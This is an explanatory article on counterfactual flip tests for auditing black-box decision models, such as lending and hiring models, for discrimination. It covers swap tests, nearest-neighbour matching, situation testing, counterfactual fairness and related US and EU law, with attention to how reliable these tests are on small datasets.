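# Counterfactual flip tests for auditing black-box models, and their reliability on small datasets

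## What a flip test asks, and what the auditor can see

A counterfactual flip test checks whether a decision-making model discriminates. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns a modest salary, has held her job for four years and has missed one card payment. The auditor wants to know whether the model would have accepted her had she been a man. The bank never received that application, so the auditor has to construct a male counterpart for her, compare the two decisions, and do the same for the other women in the data.

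The auditor can get the stand-in by changing the sex field on the woman's application to "male" and running the model again, by finding a real man whose application resembles hers, or by matching the whole group of women to the whole group of men so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. With any of these methods, a difference between the two decisions could have several explanations. The model may use sex, or it may use a proxy, meaning something correlated with sex, such as a gap in employment. The man may also have been the better credit risk, in which case the test has produced a false positive. Telling these explanations apart is the main difficulty of flip testing, and it gets harder as the dataset gets smaller.

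### The notation

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law or the auditor forbids unequal treatment. The favourable outcome is the decision the applicant hopes for, such as being offered a loan, an interview or a tenancy. Group d is the group that the auditor suspects is at a disadvantage, and group a is the comparison group. The letters come from *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, a page by Amazon Web Services that refers to a "disfavored facet d" and a "favored facet a".

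The edited, matched or generated case with which the auditor compares a person is that person's counterpart. A flip is a pair in which the person and the counterpart receive different decisions. Flips come in two directions. F+ is the number of people in group d whom the model refuses while it accepts their counterpart, and F− is the number whom it accepts while it refuses their counterpart. (The original paper on the optimal-transport version of the test uses the opposite signs.) With n_d for the size of group d, two rates follow:

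net flip rate = (F+ − F−) / n_d

gross flip rate = (F+ + F−) / n_d

Take an invented audit of 40 women, each with one male counterpart:

| | Counterpart accepted | Counterpart refused |
|---|---|---|
| Woman accepted | 23 | 2 (F−) |
| Woman refused | 6 (F+) | 9 |

The net rate is (6 − 2)/40, or 10 percent, and the gross rate is (6 + 2)/40, or 20 percent. The model accepted 25 of the women and 29 of the counterparts, or 62.5 and 72.5 percent, a gap of 10 percentage points. This gap matches the net rate because the 23 pairs in which both people succeed count equally towards both acceptance rates and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The net flip rate therefore always equals the counterparts' acceptance rate minus that of group d, and does not show how many individuals fared differently from their counterparts. If there were 20 flips in each direction, the net rate would be zero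 even though every woman's decision differed from her counterpart's. AWS reports only the net rate and accurately describes values near zero as cases in which the two kinds of flip balance out, but a hurried reader could easily think there were no flips. An auditor should report both rates or, better, the two counts.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two theories of discrimination, and a flip may be relevant to either. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender demands a higher income from women than from men. Disparate impact arises when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. The rule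 excludes far more women than men, though that alone does not make it unlawful. The applicants must show that the rule causes a substantial disparity. The employer may respond that the work requires the rule, but the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as step stools.

In the United States, disparate treatment remained unlawful in 2026 while federal agencies abandoned disparate impact. On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions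 to federal agencies, concluded that the Act creates liability only for intentional discrimination. The same month the Justice Department announced an opinion that the federal employment regulator's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional.

None of this repealed a statute. Section 703(k) of Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, still provides for disparate-impact claims (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*), and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive the opinion. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Two community organisations sued over the credit rule on 29 October (Rouzer,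 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

EU law prohibits both, which it calls direct and indirect discrimination. Its equality directives define direct discrimination by how another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparator, like the one a flip test constructs. Indirect discrimination is unlawful unless the rule is objectively justified.

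The reason a decision flipped therefore now matters a good deal to an auditor of an American lender. If the model used sex, the flip is evidence of conduct that every regulator still prohibits. If the model used a feature correlated with sex, and the lender did not choose that feature in order to discriminate, federal credit regulators no longer consider the result a violation, but a state attorney general might.

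A flip is not a legal finding. Disparate treatment involves intent, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* lists developers' intentions among the things that an audit of inputs and outputs cannot reveal. The absence of flips does not clear a model either. Under section 703(m) of Title VII, it is enough that a protected attribute was a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it, whereas a flip test counts only the cases in which the attribute changed the decision. If a hiring model deducts two points from every woman's score, but no woman in the data scores within two points of the cut-off, editing the sex field changes no decision. The auditor then counts zero flips, even though the model penalises every woman it scores.

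### From paired testers to software

People ran counterfactual tests on landlords and employers long before there were models to audit. In a paired test of a landlord, two testers of different race, with matching incomes, jobs and references, enquire about the same flat, and the organisers compare what the landlord tells each of them. The weakness of this test is that the testers differ in manner, accent and dress however carefully the organisers choose them, and the landlord may respond to any of these differences.

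Hiring researchers avoided this problem by sending written applications instead of actors. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered real help-wanted advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied the name at the top. As Cen and Alur recount, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks on average than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names. The experimenter can keep everything else on the résumé the same, which is impossible with a pair of actors, although a name may suggest class or age as well as race.

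Audits of software grew out of this tradition. Cen and Alur cite many, covering discrimination on online platforms, search engines that favour their owner's products, and personalised content. They also explain why the method suits software better than people. To audit a firm's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them a stack of applications and watch them decide. That is expensive, and recruiters who know they are being audited can behave differently. With a model, the auditor can run the same application a thousand times at little cost.

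Cen and Alur go further and describe the results of such audits as guaranteed to be faithful to the model's behaviour in practice. This seems too strong, because it depends on the firm giving the auditor the same model that it uses on its customers, and on the model always returning the same decision for the same input. Language models often return different decisions for the same input, so some of their flips would have occurred without any edit.

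### Query access and log access

An auditor has black-box access when they can see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Cen and Alur use the term more narrowly, for an auditor who can submit inputs they choose and observe the outputs. We can call this query access, as distinct from log access, where the auditor has only a record of past decisions. The code, weights and training data stay hidden in both cases, but the two kinds of access permit different tests.

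With query access the auditor can perform a swap test: change the sex field in the refused woman's application, leave the rest alone, and submit it. Her counterpart is a file that the auditor has written, so the test needs no men at all. Forty women yield forty pairs. The auditor can also run the test before the bank puts the model into use, on applicants who do not exist yet, which Cen and Alur call a prospective audit. (If the model takes no sex field, of course, there is nothing to swap.)

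An auditor who has only the model's logs can't run a swap test, because the logs record the decision on a woman's application as she submitted it, not on the same application with her sex changed. The auditor must instead find her counterpart among the men who did apply, using nearest-neighbour matching or optimal transport. This is a matched flip test, and its reliability is limited by how many comparable men applied. An auditor who can query the model may also want to run matched tests, because they can detect the effect of features correlated with sex, which a swap leaves unchanged.

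The log may also omit applicants' group membership, which the auditor needs for a matched test, because Regulation B limits US lenders' collection of certain protected information, according to the CFPB. It may lack some of the features that the model used, or record the final decision after a loan officer overruled the model. If it records the overruled decision, the auditor is testing the bank as a whole rather than the model, though that may be what a court cares about. In employment law, section 703(k) of Title VII lets a claimant treat a decision-making process as a single practice if the claimant can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

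Auditors seldom choose what access they get to a model. Firms guard their models as trade secrets, and Cen and Alur note that the law often protects them: California's consumer privacy act does not oblige a business to divulge trade secrets in its risk assessments, and European data-protection authorities must keep their demands necessary and proportionate. Journalists and researchers often work without the firm's cooperation. Even when a system is open to the public, its inputs may be too complex for an outsider to manipulate (a social media feed depends on years of a user's behaviour), so outsiders rely more on observational records. Cen and Alur also discuss Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that black-box access of any kind is insufficient for a rigorous audit, in part because overly simple black-box tests can mislead. This concern is more pressing when the dataset is small.

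### Where error enters, and what counts as small

Error enters a flip test at two points: when the auditor forms the pairs, and when the auditor counts the flips.

Pairing goes wrong when the counterpart differs from the original person in more than sex. If the closest man in the log has held his job for nine years, the woman has held hers for four, and the model uses job tenure, the pair will flip whether or not the model uses sex. The part of a comparison that comes from such differences is called match error. A swap test avoids match error because its two files differ only in sex, but it can produce a counterpart who resembles no real man.

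Even when every pair is perfect, the measured flip rate can be wrong because the people in the data are a sample. Suppose the decision would flip for 15 percent of all the women who might apply. An auditor who tests 20 of them will find three flips on average, but by chance alone will find one or none about one time in six, and five or more about as often. Two careful auditors could report rates of 5 and 25 percent for the same model.

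The two errors need different remedies. Adding men to the log gives each woman a closer counterpart but leaves the number of pairs unchanged. Increasing that number requires adding women, which doesn't improve the matches.

The number of rows is a poor guide to whether a dataset is small. If a log has 10,000 applications but only 40 came from women, the auditor can make only 40 comparisons, even with plenty of men to match. If the model accepted 35 of the women, F+ cannot exceed five, because only a refused woman can contribute to it. Adding another 10,000 men would not raise that limit. A log of 600 applications, half of them from women, is far more informative.

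The group that supplies the counterparts can also be too small. With 400 women and 15 men, each man serves as counterpart to about 27 women on average, so a single borderline decision about one man can create or erase dozens of flips. The auditor has 400 pairs, but the evidence about how the model treats men comes from only 15 people. The size of the smaller group therefore matters first, and it shrinks quickly when the auditor examines combinations of attributes, such as women over sixty from one ethnic minority.

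Even in a large sample, a small number of flips gives little evidence about their direction. Suppose an auditor tests 2,000 women against 2,000 well-matched men and finds four flips, three of them against the women. The result shows that flips are rare, but it shows almost nothing about direction, because four tosses of a fair coin split three to one or more unevenly in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes.

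## Changing the protected attribute and querying the model again

In the swap test, an auditor with query access changes the sex on the refused woman's application to male and queries the model again. This lets the auditor compare her with a male counterpart even if no man ever applied. Here x is everything on her application except her sex, d is her sex as submitted, and f(x, d) is the model's decision on the original application.

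1. Submit the application unchanged and record f(x, d). This is worth doing even if the log already holds a decision, because the bank may have updated the model since.
2. Change the sex field from d to a, leave x alone, submit the application again and record f(x, a).
3. Compare the two and add any flip to F+ or F−.
4. Repeat for every woman in the data and divide the counts by the number of women.

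*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gave an early formal version of this test, defining "causal discrimination" as the fraction of inputs on which changing only the protected characteristic changes the output. This is the same measure as the gross flip rate and the "Unfairness Score" described in the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). Galhotra and colleagues motivate it with an imaginary bank that lends to a random 30 percent of purple applicants and to the 30 percent of green applicants with the most savings. Comparing acceptance rates reveals no discrimination because the rates are equal, but changing only the applicant's color reveals it, since a purple applicant with no savings who got a loan by chance would be refused if green.

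### What a single flip establishes

If the model is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same decision for the same input, every flip is an exact fact about the model. There is no match error, and the auditor observes the counterpart's decision instead of guessing it. Suppose that three of 40 women flip from refusal to acceptance. The model refused those three and accepts the same applications marked "male", regardless of who else is in the dataset. But a sample of only 40 women limits how far the flip rate generalises to the bank's other applicants.

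The auditor can also make up more applications. Themis, a tool from Galhotra and colleagues, generates them from a schema that lists the input fields and the values each can take. It does not need the correct decision for any application, because it only checks whether the two decisions in a pair agree. The team ran it on 20 software systems, 12 of them from earlier work that aimed to avoid discrimination. Some of the systems meant to avoid discrimination still discriminated against as much as 98 percent of the inputs in part of the input space.

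Galhotra and colleagues argue that testing only real-world inputs can hide discrimination. That is right if the question is whether the model uses the attribute at all. But a flip rate over invented applications is harder to interpret, since it describes possible applications rather than the people who apply. *Latent Imitator* (2023) therefore generates "natural" test cases, meaning ones likely to occur in the real population. An auditor with few real applicants could reasonably use invented ones to look for flips, but should calculate the flip rate from the real ones.

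### Models that never receive the attribute

If the model has no sex field, f(x, d) and f(x, a) are the same query, and the test returns zero flips on any dataset. The model may still disadvantage women through proxies. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) illustrates this with a synthetic hiring model that hires men and women at different rates, although its only inputs are hair length and work experience, which both correlate with gender in the data. Galhotra and colleagues describe a real example from 2016, when Amazon used software to choose areas for free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood got the service.

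Removing the obvious proxies does not solve the problem either. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to guess people's gender from the other features in Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. With gender and marital status removed, the classifiers reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of about 0.94, meaning they gave a randomly chosen man a more "male" score than a randomly chosen woman about 94 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The team then removed age, race and every feature that correlated strongly with a protected one. The AUC fell only to about 0.80, though the classifiers were now right about 75 percent of the time, against 68 percent for calling everyone male. This shows that a model could reconstruct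 gender from the remaining features, but not that any particular lending model does.

### Edited records that resemble nobody

A swap can also mislead by producing an application that no one would submit. Suppose the woman's file records eight months of maternity leave. Changing the sex field makes it describe a man on maternity leave, a combination absent from the bank's training data. The model will return a decision, but nothing in its training ensures that the decision is sensible. Black and colleagues prefer test inputs that resemble the training data because the model's responses to them are more likely to reflect how it behaves in use. A flip on such an unrealistic file still proves that the decision depends on the sex field for that input, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats men.

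One remedy is to edit the dependent fields too, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does. Maternity leave is easy to edit, but occupation is harder because the woman might have had a different job had she been a man. Once the auditor changes her occupation, a flip may reflect the job instead of her sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the question has no answer until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider. A more modest precaution is to leave x alone and recount the flips, excluding any edited file that combines values no real man could have.

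### Setting several features to a privileged baseline

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, edits several fields at once. The auditor divides the features into merit features, which a fair model may use, and protected proxies, which should not affect the outcome. The auditor then sets every proxy to the value of the privileged group (group a in our terms), and queries the model again. With s(x) for the score of the full record x, including its protected fields, and x₀ for the edited record, the shift is

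Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x₀)

and the decision flips if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The shift is useful in its own right. It would expose a model that deducts two points from every woman, even if the deduction never changed a decision.

Barach tried the method on two logistic regression models trained for the purpose, one on Adult and one on COMPAS. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants in which the favourable outcome is a low-risk assessment.

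| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Fields edited | sex, race, age over forty | race |
| Decisions that flip | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Harmed (refused as recorded, accepted at the baseline) | 0.90% | 2.65% |

These are percentages of all decisions, not of group d. African-American defendants make up 60.2 percent of the COMPAS records, so about 4.4 percent of these defendants lose a favourable assessment because of the race field.

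If 8.0 percent of decisions on Adult flip and 0.90 percent are harmed, then 7.1 percent flip the other way, with the model accepting the candidate as recorded and rejecting the same candidate at the "privileged" baseline. This logistic regression gives each feature its own weight, so moving every protected field to its higher-scoring value could only raise the score. At least one baseline value must therefore lower it. Age seems the likely cause. Barach counts people of forty and over as disadvantaged, in line with age-discrimination law, but older people often earn more, and this model predicts earnings. Reading the 8.0 percent as the share of candidates harmed would overstate the harm almost ninefold.

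Barach also reports that the size of the shift identifies flipped decisions with an AUC of 0.963 on Adult and 1.000 on COMPAS. This does not validate the test, because the paper uses the flip itself as the "operational ground truth". The shift and the flip come from the same two queries, so the AUC shows only that large shifts cross the threshold more often than small ones. Closeness to the threshold, which ignores what the protected fields contributed, has an AUC of 0.883 on Adult. A real validation would use models with a known amount of built-in discrimination and measure how much of it the test recovers.

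The "proxies" in these experiments are the protected attributes themselves, so the method swaps either one field or three. It treats education and working hours as merit features and leaves them unchanged. When Barach corrected every flipped decision on Adult, the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 that US regulators have used as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features that correlate with the protected attributes.

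Editing three fields together also makes it harder to tell which one caused a flip. One rejected candidate in the Adult data scores 28.1 as recorded and 66.3 at the baseline. Barach's explanation assigns 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These add up to 21.5, just over half of the 38.1-point shift, because they come from a linear approximation of the model's scores. The auditor needs one more query, with only the sex field changed, to learn whether this candidate would have succeeded as a man of the same age and race.

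### Starting from the decision instead

Cornacchia and colleagues designed a test for models that take no protected attribute as input. It changes the decision first, then checks whether the person's predicted group changes too. Their example is Anna, a researcher with a good income who has had a permanent contract for only two months. The bank's model refuses her a loan. A search program then looks for changes to her file that would get the loan approved, such as a longer contract, a higher income or different recurring payments. A separate classifier predicts the sex of the person in the altered file. If it predicts that the original Anna is a woman and the approved version is a man, this counts as a "counterfactual flip". Here, "flip" refers to the change in predicted group, not the change in decision, which the search produces deliberately.

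The team generated 100 versions of each refused applicant that the model would accept, and calculated how often the applicant's apparent group changed. In a test of logistic regression on the Adult dataset, the rate was 67 percentage points higher for women than for men when the program invented these versions, and 76 points higher when it picked them from real records.

A case like Anna's does not necessarily show bias, although Cornacchia and colleagues say that it "demonstrates decision bias". By Barach's tally, 30.4 percent of the men in Adult and 10.9 percent of the women are high earners, and since two-thirds of the records are men's, about 85 percent of the high earners are men. If each refused person's file were replaced with that of a random high earner, about 85 percent of the women would become men and 15 percent of the men would become women. This 70-point gap would appear even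 if the model predicted income perfectly. A large gap therefore shows that the features that lead to acceptance are more common among men. That is relevant to disparate impact and may help an auditor find proxies, but it does not show that the model treats anyone differently because of sex.

The reverse test also depends heavily on the second classifier, which needs its own data. On a German credit dataset with only 100 test cases, two of the ten models produced no flips for women, which the team attributes to the small test set and the classifier's low accuracy. The classifier was right 69 percent of the time, no better than labeling every applicant male, since 69 percent of the applicants are men.

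### Counterfactual fairness

A swap asks what the model would do if the form said "male". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what it would do if the woman had been a man all along, with whatever else that would have changed, such as her occupation or the gap in her employment. To answer, they need a causal model: a set of equations that say how each feature X arises from the protected attribute A and from background factors U, such as temperament or talent, which A does not affect. The calculation has three steps. Infer U from the person's record, set A to the other value, and recompute the features from the equations before running the predictor on them. The predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

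P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

where the subscript gives the value to which the calculation sets A.

This can reverse the result of a swap. In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If preference for red cars is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, a driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3.

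| Premium | As recorded | Swap (A becomes 0, X stays 3) | Causal counterfactual (A becomes 0, X becomes 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to X | 3 | 3, no change | 2, changes |
| Equal to X − A | 2 | 3, changes | 2, no change |

The first premium is calculated without race and passes the swap test, but this driver pays for a taste that has nothing to do with accidents. The second is calculated using race to remove the effect of that taste, so the driver pays only for aggressiveness. This makes it counterfactually fair, but it fails the swap test. Kusner and colleagues prove the same result for all linear models of this form. However good the reason, the second insurer charges two people with the same car different amounts because of their race, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. The swap test is closer to the legal question here, while counterfactual fairness better addresses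 who deserves to pay more.

Evidence is mixed on whether leaving race out of a model backfires in real data. Using a survey of 21,790 US law students, Kusner and colleagues found that omitting race and sex brought a model of first-year grades somewhat closer to counterfactual fairness. Mahajan (2025), in *CausalFairnessInAction*, reports the opposite for law-school data. Changing a Black student's race to white raised the predicted grade by 0.50 when the model omitted race, but the change was 0.001 when the model included it. The 0.001 figure is hard to reconcile with Mahajan's other results. The model that includes race predicts grades 0.978 higher for white students, and Mahajan attributes this gap entirely to race, either directly or through test scores and earlier grades. Changing a student's race and recomputing those scores and grades should then move the prediction by about 0.978.

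The main drawback for an auditor with little data is that someone has to supply the causal model and estimate its equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Black and colleagues warn that a wrong causal model can give misleading conclusions. Swapping the attribute requires no equations and no data to fit them. The causal model may also add less than it seems to. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also accepts both groups at equal rates, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair.

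### Whether sex or race can change alone

According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the usual counterfactual view is that race caused worse treatment if the person would have been treated better had their race, and only their race, been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the idea of changing only race. To switch race while everything else about a person stays the same, we have to reduce it to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. But if race is a social category that slavery, segregation and immigration law produced, it also shapes how others interpret a person's remaining traits. Two people with "the same" traits but different races would then not be otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann regards the more familiar objection, that nobody can change a person's race, as a practical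 difficulty that researchers can get around, for instance by changing the name on a résumé.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument about causal models, which assume modularity, meaning that each causal link can be altered without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic. Believing in papal infallibility and attending Mass are part of what Catholicism is. If a causal diagram treats them as effects of being Catholic and holds them fixed, it is unclear what remains of being Catholic to have any other effect.

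Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal analyst would hold the department fixed and look for a direct effect of sex. Kusner and colleagues would accept the remaining disparity if the choice of department was the applicant's own. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that mathematics attracting mostly men is part of the social meaning of sex, so holding department fixed removes some of what the analyst wanted to study. They add that if sex were only a physical trait, like attached earlobes, rejecting people for it might be irrational or unkind, but it would not be the distinctive wrong we call discrimination.

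*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two replies that keep the counterfactual method. Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose changing the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself, and Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of components that one can change separately. Kusner and colleagues similarly treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, and they consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) drops modularity and uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace a change back to the earlier conditions that would have had to differ. Changing perceived race has become the standard reply, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), who note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race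 with disparate treatment and that claims in court may depend on it.

The objection is much weaker against a swap test, because the auditor is changing the sex field in a record, not anyone's sex, and can do so without altering the other fields. The test measures how the model responds to that field, which is close to what Greiner and Rubin propose. The objection matters more when a model passes. If career gaps and certain job titles are part of what it is to be a woman in a given labour market, a model that penalises them treats women worse, and a swap will not detect it. The objection also applies more strongly to counterfactual fairness, because its equations represent sex as affecting the rest of a person's life through separable mechanisms.

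### Which flips are evidence of disparate treatment

A swap gives the best evidence when the auditor changes only the protected field, the resulting application is one that a real man could have submitted, and the model is deterministic and the same one the bank uses. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and all else had been equal. With such a swap, an auditor can answer that question directly for a model, though the result doesn't show what the bank intended. Flips in either direction count, because the law also forbids treating men worse for being men.

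If the auditor also edited other fields, a flip shows only that at least one of the edits mattered, and the auditor needs further queries to separate their effects. Suppose a loan requires a score of 60 and a woman scores 50, having lost six points for being female and six for a gap in her employment. Changing only her sex raises her score to 56, as does removing only the gap. Making both edits raises it to 62, which is enough for the loan. Changing the sex field alone doesn't flip the decision, even though her sex lowered her score, so the auditor should ask for scores wherever the bank will provide them.

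Suppose that removing an applicant's employment gap is enough to get her the loan, but changing her sex does not change her score. The evidence then points to the gap being a proxy for sex, and to disparate impact, unless the bank chose to penalise employment gaps to exclude women. The same applies to a model that does badly on the reverse test or fails counterfactual fairness, but whose output does not change when the protected attribute is changed.

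## Comparing each person with the nearest member of the other group

With log access, the simplest counterpart for a woman is the man whose application most resembles hers. Amazon offers a test of this kind, under the name "counterfactual fliptest", in SageMaker Clarify, a tool for detecting bias in machine-learning models. The tool launched in December 2020, according to Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, who wanted people with no expertise in fairness to be able to use it. The test has four steps:

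1. Choose a distance, meaning a formula that turns the differences between two applications into a single number. The protected attribute and the decision stay out of it.
2. For each woman, find the k men at the smallest distance from her. These are her nearest neighbours.
3. Compare the model's decision on her with its decisions on them, and add any flip to F+ or F−.
4. Compute FT = (F+ − F−) / n_d.

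FT is the net flip rate, with nearest neighbours as the counterparts. It ranges from −1 to +1, and reaches +1 only if the model refuses every woman and accepts every counterpart. If the model returns a continuous score, AWS applies a threshold to turn it into a yes or no.

Suppose a model ignores sex and accepts anyone with an income of at least 50 thousand. Six women and four men apply, and the men earn 35, 53, 60 and 80 thousand. With k = 1, the pairs are as follows.

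| Woman's income | Decision | Nearest man's income | Decision | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | refused | 35 | refused | none |
| 42 | refused | 35 | refused | none |
| 48 | refused | 53 | accepted | F+ |
| 51 | accepted | 53 | accepted | none |
| 55 | accepted | 53 | accepted | none |
| 72 | accepted | 80 | accepted | none |

FT is 1/6, or about 17 percent, while a swap test gives zero. The one flip is due to match error, because the man closest to the woman earning 48 earns more than the cut-off. The pairing is also uneven, with the man earning 53 matched to three women and the man earning 60 matched to none. If the auditor instead starts from the men and finds the nearest woman to each, there are no flips.

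### How many neighbours to use

A single neighbour may be unusual, so an auditor may prefer to use several. But their outcomes can differ, and AWS's definition doesn't specify the number of neighbours, k, or how to resolve such differences. With k = 3 in the income example, the men nearest to each refused woman earn 35, 53 and 60, and the model accepted two of them.

| Rule for k = 3 | FT |
|---|---|
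| All three neighbours must have the opposite decision | 0 |
| Take the neighbours' average acceptance rate | 22% |
| Take the majority decision | 50% |

Raising k also brings in men who are less similar to each woman. The woman earning 30 now has a neighbour who earns twice as much. With k = 4, every woman is compared with all the men, so the test no longer matches similar people. Under the averaging rule, FT then becomes the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, 75 minus 50 percent.

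These choices matter more now that new users have to write the test themselves, because AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can continue to use it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to compute the bias metrics in their own code. It describes the metrics for trained models as standardised functions of each group's confusion matrix, the table of its right and wrong predictions. But the fliptest also depends on which man resembles which woman, and a confusion matrix doesn't record that. Two teams could both follow AWS's formula correctly, and one could report 0 percent and the other 50 percent for the same six women.

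### Scaling and mixed data

When people are compared on more than one feature, the units affect who is nearest. Suppose a woman earns $48,000 and has held her job for four years. One man earns $48,500 and has held his job for fifteen years, and a second man earns $50,000 and has held his for four. If the auditor adds up the differences in dollars and years, the first man is nearer, with a distance of 511 compared with 2,000. If the auditor records income in thousands of dollars, the second man is nearer, with a distance of 2 compared with 11.5.

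The usual remedy is to divide each difference by the feature's range in the data. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, do this with Gower's distance, which also handles categories such as marital status. For m features,

d(x, x′) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

where dᵢ is the absolute difference divided by the range for a numerical feature. For a categorical feature, dᵢ is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. If incomes span $100,000 and job tenures span 40 years, the two men are now at distances of 0.14 and 0.01, whatever the units.

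In Gower's distance, a difference in marital status counts as much as the difference between the lowest and highest incomes in the data, which few lenders would think sensible. The income range also depends on the two most extreme applicants. If one rich applicant stretches it to $2 million, a $50,000 difference in income counts the same as one year of job tenure. In a small log, one such applicant can change many of the pairs.

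The auditor wants to compare people who are similar in the ways that matter to the decision, but doesn't know how much weight a black-box model gives each feature. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from data, though a small log may not contain enough data to learn them well. An auditor can also set a maximum distance, as Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest, and drop anyone with no neighbour within it. In the income example, a limit of 4 removes the false flip but also drops four of the six women.

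### Flips that cancel

In the income example, all the flips had to go the same way. As a woman's income rises, the income of the man nearest to her never falls, so with one feature, one cut-off and one neighbour, the test can't produce both F+ and F−. Matching on a second feature makes both possible. Suppose the model still uses only income, but the auditor matches on income and years in the job, counting one year as equal to $1,000.

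| Woman (income, years) | Decision | Nearest man (income, years) | Decision | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 5 | refused | 33, 5 | refused | none |
| 48, 2 | refused | 52, 2 | accepted | F+ |
| 51, 10 | accepted | 47, 10 | refused | F− |
| 75, 5 | accepted | 78, 5 | accepted | none |

The net rate is (1 − 1)/4, or zero, and the gross rate is 2/4, or 50 percent. The net rate happens to give the right impression here because the two errors cancel.

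This comparison would give an equally low figure for a model that does discriminate. Suppose that, for incomes between 40 and 60, a model accepts men only if they have less than five years in the job and women only if they have more. Outside that band it applies the ordinary cut-off. It makes the same eight decisions as the model that uses only income, so no analysis of these rows could distinguish the two models. With query access, the auditor could change the sex field on the two middle applications, which would change both decisions under the discriminatory model and neither under the income-only model.

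### Situation testing

Comparing one woman's decision with her neighbours' leaves a lot resting on that one decision. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) developed an alternative from situation testing, the legal name for paired testing. For each woman, the auditor finds the k nearest other women and the k nearest men, and compares the two refusal rates:

Δp = p_c − p_t

Here p_c is the proportion of the women whom the model refused, and p_t is the proportion of the men. The woman is a potential case of discrimination if Δp exceeds a tolerance τ, which is usually zero. Alvarez and Ruggieri add a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval, whose lower limit is

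Δp − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

and they call the case statistically significant if this limit is above τ.

In the income example with k = 2, situation testing counts four of the six women as potential cases, though none is significant. The model had accepted two of the four, including the woman earning 51. Of the two women nearest to her, one was accepted and one refused, while the two nearest men were both accepted, so her Δp is 0.5. A positive Δp therefore indicates that women like her fared worse than men like her, but not that she herself did.

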